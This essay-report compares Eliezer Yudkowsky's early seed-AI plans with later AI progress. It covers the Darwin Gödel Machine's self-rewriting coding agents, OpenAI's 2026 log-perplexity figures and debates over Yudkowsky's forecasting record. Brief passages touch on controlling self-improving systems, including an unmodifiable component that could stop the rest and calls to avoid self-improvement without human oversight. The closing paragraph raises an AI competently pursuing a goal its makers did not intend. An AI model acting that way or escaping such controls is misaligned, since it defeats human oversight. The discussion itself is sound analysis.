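Yudkowsky expected a good design to make up for modest hardware. In the plan, the final computer might be one "lying around the Singularity Institute's basement", or one the institute could rent for a few days. If neither was powerful enough, the team would continue its research until a better supercomputer became available. By January 2001 he thought a cluster of ordinary computers would be enough.

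*Levels of Organization* gives the brain 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between brain cells, and treats each signal at a synapse as roughly one arithmetic operation. At 200 signals a second, that makes 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. In 2001 Yudkowsky had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. As an illustration, the same cut here would leave at most 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. A single modern AI chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup>, so hardware of that power is now easy to buy.

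But he had allowed for the computation needed to run a mind, and most of the difficulty is in training one. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. At 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, this would take nearly 500 years. The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, and their developers train them for months on hardware that costs billions of dollars.

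The amount of computing needed for a given ability falls over time. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. A small group may therefore one day train a very capable AI on the kind of budget Yudkowsky had in mind, but it would be using methods that others had discovered by spending vastly more.

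### A small team by about 2010

The plan set 2010 as a deadline rather than a forecast, but by January 2001 Yudkowsky expected the Singularity around 2008. Neither his group nor anyone else built a seed AI by either date.

He was also wrong about the size of the team, although he hedged this claim more. The plan was for the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to "a couple of dozen people", some of them publicists. He thought this might be too few to finish by 2010, but that with unlimited time they could probably reach the Singularity, a claim nobody can test. The companies that have built highly capable AI employ thousands of people, and depend on chip makers and data centres that employ many more.

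Yudkowsky's first plan was better than the one that replaced it. In 1999 he wrote that a private effort "probably won't be enough" and that the work would take an industry, which he wanted to start with a free, open-source tool for programmers. He switched to a private team in 2000, after improving his design on paper. An industry did eventually grow up around AI without using any of his designs, and tools for programmers became one of its most successful products.

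### Source code as AI's natural subject

Yudkowsky called source code "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence", meaning the environment to which an AI would be best suited. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. In 2002 he wrote that the AI of the time could not, for example, work out unaided what two different ways of storing a stack (a simple kind of list) have in common. Current models can explain this in a sentence or two.

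Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected an AI to need a special sense for code, which he called the codic cortex, and to master code long before human language. Today's language models have no such sense. They learned programming and English together by predicting text that people had written, and much of their knowledge of code comes from human programmers.

Code suits later systems largely because a computer can check it. Developers can run a program that a model has written and automatically reward the model if the program passes a set of tests. Raschka notes that this kind of training attracted most of the attention in 2025 and 2026. Mathematics has the same advantage when a computer can check the proof. Yudkowsky saw part of this in 2002, when he told Goertzel that a young AI could experiment freely with code without knowing about the outside world.

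### A program that rewrites its own code

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky warned that designing an AI to improve itself brings no benefit until the AI already has some intelligence. An AI just intelligent enough to help would at first have to work on small parts of itself, using clear performance measures that its programmers supplied.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that fits this closely. They named it after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests its rewrites where Schmidhuber's design would have to prove that they help. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round then goes like this:

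1. The program picks a parent from its archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but gives every agent some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own performance on a set of programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten tasks, and goes on to more if it does well enough.
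5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks the team used from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for instance, to edit a few lines without replacing the whole file, and to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

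Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. It improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is some evidence of what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, because the program did better when the improved agents also did the rewriting. In another version, each agent could build only on the latest one, so a single bad edit held back everything after it. The archive avoided this problem. Two of the steps that led to the best SWE-bench agent had temporarily lowered the score.

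The changes also worked with other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved one 59.5%. With o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23% to 33%.

However, the language model never changed, and neither did the rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new versions to keep. The team had also deliberately started with a very basic agent. The best agent the program produced was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, and worse than the leading commercial ones. The program had mostly caught up with human programmers, and Zhang and colleagues did not know whether it would keep improving if they ran it for longer.

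The comparison with EURISKO supports Yudkowsky's warning. EURISKO had too little knowledge of programming to rewrite its own main loop, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine began with a model that could already program. Five researchers were able to build it because they could rent that model from a company. Like Lenat, they prevented the program from modifying part of itself. They suggest that future systems might include an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and stop it.

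Other researchers are removing some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also change their procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive all its descendants are. This comes closer than a test score to measuring *r*, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. But these programs mainly rewrite the software around a language model, and most of the ability is in the model.

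### How fast the models are improving

The laboratories improve the models themselves, and in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how quickly. It measured "log-perplexity", which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase. If the model gave probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub> to the N words or symbols that actually came next, then

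log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / N.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main scores, where lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct next symbol a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

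METR fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the score fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

An intelligence explosion would begin with an acceleration like this, but such an acceleration can have other causes. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) objected that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had then described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research that all produced results at once. If so, a backlog of ordinary human work could explain the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurements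 were flawed. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

The backlog explains the timing well even if AI did none of the research, though AI may have helped. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, was conceivable as soon as 2027, so he was evidently describing something that had not yet happened.

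The laboratories are much more cautious about recursive self-improvement than the institute was in 2000. The 1999 plan had aimed to start it as soon as possible. Pachocki proposed that each company agree not to pass certain scores until it is better able to understand and monitor its models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. He supported shared measures but warned that this one leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

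### Where the laboratories stand on the 2002 scale

Yudkowsky's 2002 scale for how programmers and an AI share the work has four stages. No laboratory seems to have used it, so the placement here is this report's own. The leading laboratories fit stage 3 best, where the AI does much of the work but nearly all progress depends on human creativity. AI writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research, well beyond the handful of improvements in stage 2. In stage 4, the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as people, but less well or less often. AI's original work in mathematics suggests that this stage may be close. The fit is rough because Yudkowsky imagined one AI rewriting itself, whereas a laboratory uses one model to help build the next.

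The share of code written by AI makes its contribution look larger than it is. If writing code used to take 40% of the time in a research project and now took none, the project would run about 1.7 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.4)). People would still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and judge the results.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI is heading for a sudden leap to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adapt to new technology. But slow adaptation elsewhere would not by itself slow research inside AI laboratories.

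Choosing research questions may be a bottleneck, since the choices are hard to score automatically. If AI remains poor at it, *r* could stay below 1 for a long time, however much code AI writes. But some important parts of AI research are easy to check. A computer can calculate log-perplexity, for example, so AI might learn to lower it quickly while remaining poor at judging whether the resulting model is safe.

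### What the early forecasts say about the later ones

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky's early mistakes are a reason to be careful with his later warnings. He wrote it in June 2022, mostly after Yudkowsky had published a very bleak essay about humanity's chances. Garfinkel describes Yudkowsky's forecasting record as mixed at best. Among his examples, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause extinction soon and believed his own team could build a general AI before 2010. Yudkowsky was also confident that AI progress would be sudden, happen mostly in one place and need little computing power. Garfinkel concludes that people should take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously without giving much extra weight to his confidence.

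The example about computing power is the most relevant to the danger. An AI that runs in a basement could take everyone by surprise, but one that needs an enormous data centre is much harder to hide, and its owner will probably have competitors close behind. The example about 2010 is less clear-cut because the plan presents that year as a deadline. But Garfinkel did not simply mistake a deadline for a forecast, since Yudkowsky expected 2008 and the institute guessed 2005 to 2020.

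Some people who disagreed with Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident. One of them argued that readers should correct for this and still give considerable weight to a more moderate version of his views, rather than rely on cautious researchers who are better calibrated but make few new claims. Another reader answered that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities, so people can learn from an original thinker which possibilities to consider and then estimate the probabilities themselves. Garfinkel later added a note to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* saying that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

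In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's figures that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which score. This is a fair point against anyone who claims to have foreseen it all, but it is also a reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster. By 2008 Yudkowsky had publicly disowned much of his early work, which shows that he could admit mistakes but not that he had become better at judging how confident to be.

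His record is a good reason to doubt his predicted dates and his view that a single machine would suddenly overtake the world. It weakens his argument about the smiling mannequins much less, because an AI could competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend whether it was built in a large company's data centre or in a basement.
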